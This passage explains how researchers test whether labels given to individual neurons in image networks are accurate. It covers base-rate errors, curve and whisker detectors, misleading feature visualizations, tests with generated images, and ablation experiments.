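The neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responds to Monarchs. It separates them from other pictures quite well, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the photographs above its best threshold show something else, so someone who took its activity as a sign of a Monarch would nearly always be wrong. This is possible because Monarchs are rare in the dataset, with about 580 other photographs for every Monarch. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the other photographs are above the threshold, but 9% of them still outnumber the Monarchs by about 50 to 1. That ratio works out at 98%, slightly below the published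 figure.

The same arithmetic applies to the airplane neuron that Bau and colleagues tested on ImageNet. Its accuracy of 85.6% is an average over pictures of airplanes and other pictures. If it makes mistakes equally often on both, 14.4% of the other pictures activate it above its threshold. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so about 99% of the pictures that activate it above the threshold would come from other classes. The neuron can therefore look like a fairly good airplane detector or a very poor one, depending on which number a paper reports.

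Gale and colleagues also examined 49 neurons that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in newer networks. They used 100 photographs from each ImageNet class, and three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 photographs were buses. These are four of the neurons:

| Neuron | Network and training | IoU for "bus" | Mean activation for buses | Mean activation for the rest | Buses in the top 100 |
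|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | VGG-16, places | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| 824 | GoogLeNet, places | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| 494 | GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| 582 | GoogLeNet, objects | 0.08 | 125.7 | 22.0 | 58 |

Unit 494 has the highest IoU for "bus" in its network, but none of its 100 most activating photographs came from a bus class. Unit 582 did much better despite a lower IoU. All 49 neurons responded more to buses than to other things on average, so the labels aren't arbitrary. Some of the photographs from other classes that activated these neurons may also contain buses, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label.

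Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, though they acknowledge that this depends on how strictly we use the term. They also conclude that some neurons respond strongly to unknown features that are only weakly correlated with an object category, which bears more directly on wrong labels.

### Neuron 62 and "buffet"

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) proposes publishing an error margin with each label. The researchers studied 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained to recognize scenes. A reasoning program had chosen the labels from about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. For each label, they collected pictures from Google Images and measured how often the neuron responded to pictures of other things.

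Neuron 62 has the label "buffet", and 83.6% of the buffet pictures activated it. The table shows how many of the other pictures also activated it. The last column is a check on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs. Paid workers added missing annotations to 1,050 images for this check.

| Activation required | Google pictures without a buffet | ADE20K pictures without a buffet |
|---|---|---|
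| Above zero | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| Above 20% of the neuron's maximum | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| Above 40% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Above 60% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The 12.4% is the share of non-buffet pictures that push the neuron above 20% of its maximum. The paper instead treats it as an approximate upper limit on how often the label "buffet" is wrong when the neuron exceeds that threshold. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. At most 84 of these exceed the threshold, along with about 1,225 of the other 9,900, so the label would be wrong for at least about 94% of the pictures above the threshold. The error rate would be near 12.4% only if about half of all pictures showed a buffet.

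The margin also roughly doubled in the second collection. Other labels did better, and for a pair of neurons that respond to buildings, the figure fell from 12.3% to 5.2%. Depending on the threshold, between 13 and 23 of the 33 labels had significantly lower rates on ADE20K than on the Google pictures.

Requiring several neurons to be active at once reduced the errors. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 all respond to skyscrapers, and each exceeded 20% of its maximum on 21–27% of the pictures without a skyscraper. All three passed that threshold together on only 3.0% of those pictures. Dalal and colleagues expect this, because they assume that a network spreads information over groups of neurons. If they are right, a label such as "skyscraper" may fit the group better than any single neuron in it.

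### What a strict threshold hides

The buffet figures also show why a neuron can look much more selective when a test counts only its strongest responses. Neuron 62 exceeds 60% of its maximum on fewer than 1% of the Google pictures without a buffet, but it responds at some level to a third of them. Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of positions, so weaker responses to other things never lower the IoU.

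A neuron's weaker responses can make up most of its activity. In Gale and colleagues' test, VGG-16's unit 20 responds about ten times as strongly to buses as to other pictures. But only 0.3% of the pictures show a bus, so buses account for about 3% of the neuron's total activity.

Activity below the threshold may not matter to the network. If a max-pooling step follows, only the largest value in each neighbourhood gets through. A later neuron can also have a negative bias, a constant subtracted from its total, so that small inputs don't activate it. But many small inputs can add up. A researcher could test this by silencing only the activity below the threshold, then only the activity above it, and comparing the loss of accuracy. The usual ablation removes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

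### Curve detectors as a model case

Even a neuron with few false alarms may respond to something that appears alongside its concept rather than to the concept itself. To check for this, researchers have to deliberately change the pictures. The most thorough example is the 2020 study of ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer.

The researchers first looked at photographs from the whole range of activity of one neuron, unit 379, which is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. The photographs that activated it most contained clear curves at one orientation. Those that activated it weakly had curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Those with activations around zero mostly had straight lines or no curve. The most negative totals, measured before the network sets negative ones to zero, came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

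One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images into clear curves, imperfect curves, curves at opposing orientations and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each activated the neuron. Nearly all the images that activated it strongly showed curves, but many that activated it weakly seemed unrelated. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by its size and how often it occurred. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. That is far more than the 3% for buses, but the two figures come from differently chosen images, and curves are much more common than buses.

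Many of the photographs that activated unit 379 most were of clocks, so its label could easily have been "clock". To rule out that label, the researchers multiplied the activity of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to unit 379. Each product is the exact contribution of one input, so they could trace the neuron's response back to parts of the picture. The contributions came from the curves. Tracing the contributions also revealed faint curves in many of the images that had seemed unrelated, but this finding is less convincing because someone who expects curves may see them in an ambiguous picture.

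Drawings gave stronger evidence, since a drawn curve isn't part of a larger object such as a clock. The researchers varied the orientation and radius of simple curves and measured each neuron's response. Some drawings activated a neuron 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled made little difference. Sharp angles also activated the neurons, but less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners. When they rotated a picture, one neuron's activity fell as that of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. Together, the neurons responded to curves at nearly every orientation.

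The researchers also examined the weights to see how the network builds its curve detectors from smaller curves and lines in earlier layers, then built an artificial version by hand that reproduces the detectors. A description is unlikely to pass this test by coincidence. If a network built from it behaves like the original, the description must include most of what the neuron computes. The label "clock" doesn't explain how to build a neuron that responds to a plain drawn arc.

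The evidence has gaps. The neurons respond partly to straight edges, and barely visible changes to a drawing can shift the response by several standard deviations. Most images labelled as curves activated unit 379 weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They didn't publish a precision-recall plot. These neurons might also do poorly by Gale and colleagues' standards.

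The same study shows that the simpler label isn't always the better one. Unit 406 in the next layer looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded, puzzlingly, at two other orientations. Photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. If so, "curve" would be the wrong label, and one that names those objects would be closer.

The researchers expected this work to take a week, but it took months for ten neurons. They think a quick look at a neuron's photographs and feature visualization is enough to understand the basics.

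### An experiment for the whisker neuron

A similar but much shorter study could check the label of unit 372, which Network Dissection called "cat" and the InceptionV1 team read as left-oriented whiskers. A third possibility is that the neuron detects any thin lines at that angle. The three labels lead to different predictions:

| Picture | If it detects cats | If it detects left-oriented whiskers | If it detects thin lines at that angle |
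|---|---|---|---|
| A cat with its whiskers erased | little change | large drop | large drop |
| A cat's cheek and whiskers, with the rest of the cat hidden | large drop | little change | little change |
| The same cheek, mirrored | little change | large drop | large drop |
| A seal with whiskers at the same angle | weak response | strong response | strong response |
| Broom bristles at the same angle | weak response | weak response | strong response |

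The mirror test is the easiest because it needs no editing. It requires a crop of one cheek, because a cat facing the camera has whiskers on both sides, so its mirror image would still contain left-oriented ones. If mixed3b has a matching neuron for the other direction, that neuron's activity should rise when unit 372's falls.

Erasing whiskers also changes the picture in other ways, for example by smoothing the background. As a control, the researcher should erase equally thin marks elsewhere on the cat. If both edits lower the neuron's activity by the same amount, the whiskers weren't the cause. The edited area must fit inside the neuron's receptive field, which is at most 91 pixels wide.

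The broom test matters most for choosing between the last two labels, but its result might be ambiguous. An early neuron could respond half as strongly to bristles as to whiskers. "Thin lines, especially whiskers" would then describe it better than either label, and drawings that vary the spacing and thickness of the lines could show why it responds more to whiskers.

### How far to trust feature visualizations

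The whisker label and the curve study both rely partly on feature visualizations. For the curve detectors, optimization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded variety. That leaves open whether the optimized images represent how a neuron responds to photographs, and whether people can use them to predict its behaviour.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls the network can make its visualizations show anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that can tell, with 99.49% accuracy, whether an image is a photograph or an artificial image from the optimization process. The circuit passes on the original neuron's signal for photographs and substitutes a different signal for artificial images. The visualization can then show the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet falls only from 69.1%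 to 68.7%. With a second method, they made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 look almost the same without changing the network's accuracy.

This matters most when the network comes from someone with a reason to hide what it does, but Geirhos and colleagues also found problems in ordinary networks. They took neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared the activity that visualizations and photographs of that class produced in the layers before it. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activity from a visualization of a crocodile was no more similar to the activity from photographs of crocodiles than to that from photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose in the last third. This result counts less against visualizations of early neurons, because those images pass through only a few layers before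 reaching the neuron.

In a ResNet-50, 156 neurons never responded to any photograph in the ImageNet training set. Their visualizations look as rich as those of working neurons, so a rich visualization is no evidence that the network uses the pattern it shows.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can predict a neuron's behaviour from such images. Each participant saw nine reference images for a neuron, then two copies of a photograph that activated it strongly. A square covered part of each copy, placed in one where it lowered the neuron's activity most and in the other where it left the activity highest. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

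| Reference images | Online participants correct | Two of the researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key area | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing gives 50%, so people could do fairly well from the photograph alone, perhaps by assuming that the neuron responds to the main object. Feature visualizations and ordinary photographs each added about seven points. If visualizations isolate what causes the activity, they should have helped clearly more than ordinary photographs did.

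The experiment doesn't answer the question for the neurons discussed above. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled nine layers but only two of the parallel branches in each module, and they left out the 5×5 branch, which contains the curve detectors and probably unit 372. Many neurons in their sample may also have had no simple description, in which case no reference image would have helped much.

Gale and colleagues' participants also found few objects in the visualizations of hidden neurons. Only 4.3% of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer had visualizations in which at least 80% of people saw an object, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. Everyone saw an object in the visualizations of one of these convolutional neurons, and the common answer was "dogs". The photograph that activated it most strongly showed a retriever, but the neuron had the highest selectivity for the class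 "monitor".

### Testing labels with generated images

Drawing curves is easy, but few researchers can draw a convincing buffet. An image generator can, and this makes it possible to test thousands of labels automatically. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, give a neuron's label to a text-to-image model, run the resulting pictures through the network, and compare the neuron's activity with its activity on ordinary photographs of many other things. They use two scores. One is the AUC, which here compares the generated pictures with these ordinary photographs (the controls). The other is the mean activation difference:

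$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{generated}} - \bar{a}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{control}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average activations, and *s* is the standard deviation of the activations on the control photographs. A MAD of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is two standard deviations higher on the generated pictures than on the controls.

Kopf and colleagues first checked the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. In a ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 for correct labels and 0.47 for random ones. The average MAD was 6.46 for correct labels and −0.11 for random ones. Generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped a lot.

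The method is better than asking people whether a label fits the top photographs, because the test pictures come from the label. Kopf and colleagues also find that labels are generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones, which is consistent with the problems in AlexNet and InceptionV1.

Wrong labels are harder to reject when they are related to the right one than when they are random. Suppose the invented neuron that responds to blue is labelled "sky". Most generated skies will be blue, so they will activate the neuron more than most control photographs do, and the label will pass. The generated pictures repeat the coincidence that produced the wrong label. Exposing the error would require pictures that separate the two concepts, such as a grey sky and a blue shirt. The standard test doesn't generate pictures without the concept, so it can detect only the false alarms that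 occur in the control photographs. The AUC also did poorly in the earlier checks with damaged labels.

Later methods use generated pictures to improve labels as well as score them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that fit the neuron best and five chosen at random. A language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the method prompts the language model for a broader concept that covers the three best ones. In one case, the process moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and the broader concept was "physical exercise". On average, a quarter of the final concepts weren't in the predefined vocabularies.

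For neurons near the end of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.97 in the CoSy test, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for the three other methods. The comparison favours LINE because LINE searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate the neuron, which is nearly what CoSy measures.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation between a neuron's activity on each image and the image's similarity to the label, as judged by SigLIP. For the same ResNet50, LINE had the highest correlation of the four methods, but it was only about 0.08. On a ResNet50 trained on places, LINE had the best AUC, but Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation, 0.057 against LINE's 0.036. Rare concepts and imperfect similarity scores would keep these correlations low even for good labels. Still, a concept can explain very little of a neuron's overall activity even if pictures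 of it reliably activate the neuron.

The same paper describes a test closer to the one proposed for whiskers. An image-editing model removes the labelled concept from a picture, and the researchers measure how far the neuron's activity falls. Two earlier systems, MAIA and OpenMAIA, let a language model choose, generate and edit the test images. Such tools could run the grey-sky and blue-shirt comparison without a person designing it, provided the language model proposes "blue" as an alternative label. LINE's main experiments cover only deeper layers, where objects and scenes are more plausible labels.

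### Does the network use the neuron as that concept?

A neuron may respond to a concept without affecting the network's answers. Switching the neuron off shows which answers depend on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measures the loss of accuracy for each class separately, because a neuron that matters for one class may hardly affect average accuracy.

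Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons in VGG-16's last convolutional layer by how much removing each one damaged recognition of ski resorts in the training images. They then removed groups of these neurons and measured how accurately the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes in other images, where guessing gives 50%.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scene types |
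|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 neurons are nearly enough to recognize ski resorts, and without them the network can barely do it. The pattern held across all 365 scene types. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene lowered the network's accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Neurons that mattered for many scenes also tended to match their labels more closely.

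The experiment provides good evidence that the network relies on small groups of neurons for each scene. It can't show that the neurons' labels are right, because Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by their effect on accuracy and looked up the labels afterwards, so the numbers in the table would be the same if the "snow" neuron had a different label.

Bau and colleagues' experiments on an image generator come closer to testing the label. The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce realistic pictures of churches and their surroundings. They used the IoU to find the 20 neurons in one layer that best matched trees in the generated pictures. Switching these neurons off reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 "door" neurons to a high value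 made doors appear on buildings in a suitable size and style, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

Here the label implies a prediction that could have failed. Switching off neurons labelled "tree" should remove trees and leave other things unchanged, and it largely did. If the neurons had represented anything green, lawns should have changed as well. But the test switches off neurons in groups of 20, so one or two of them could have a wrong label without much effect on the result. It also can't be applied directly to a classifier, which outputs the name of a scene rather than an image in which trees can be counted.

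What a neuron does also depends on where its output goes. Geirhos and colleagues describe an older study of neurons whose inputs made them look like edge detectors, but whose outgoing connections showed that they helped determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. Network Dissection, like feature visualization, ignores outgoing connections.

### Predictions that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field has relied too much on results that look right. They recommend stating in advance what would count against a claim, and being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it seems. They show how to do this by improving one hypothesis in four steps.

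The first version of the claim is that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how networks work. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what "foundation" means. The second version predicts that such neurons exist. An experiment could refute that, but finding some would show little about whether they matter. The third predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. The fourth predicts where accuracy falls and by how much. Removing a curve neuron should lower accuracy on images with round objects, and the loss should be larger for more selective neurons. The fourth version also includes a rival explanation, that the network represents curves across many neurons. If so, removing the right mixture of neurons should lower accuracy more than removing any single one.

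Most neuron labels support only the second kind of claim. For VGG-16's "snow" neuron, a claim of the fourth kind would be that switching the neuron off lowers accuracy on scenes with snow, and lowers it further the more snow they contain, but has little effect on scenes with equally large white surfaces and no snow. If accuracy falls just as much on white-tiled rooms, the label is wrong. If accuracy falls on neither kind of scene, the result is harder to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos cite a language model with a well-known sentiment neuron, where removing the neuron hardly affected the model's ability to detect sentiment.

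They also point out that ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it, so a loss of accuracy doesn't show that a network needs such a neuron to do the task. In a separate study, they trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that favoured particular classes. The networks learned the task largely without such neurons, and some performed better.
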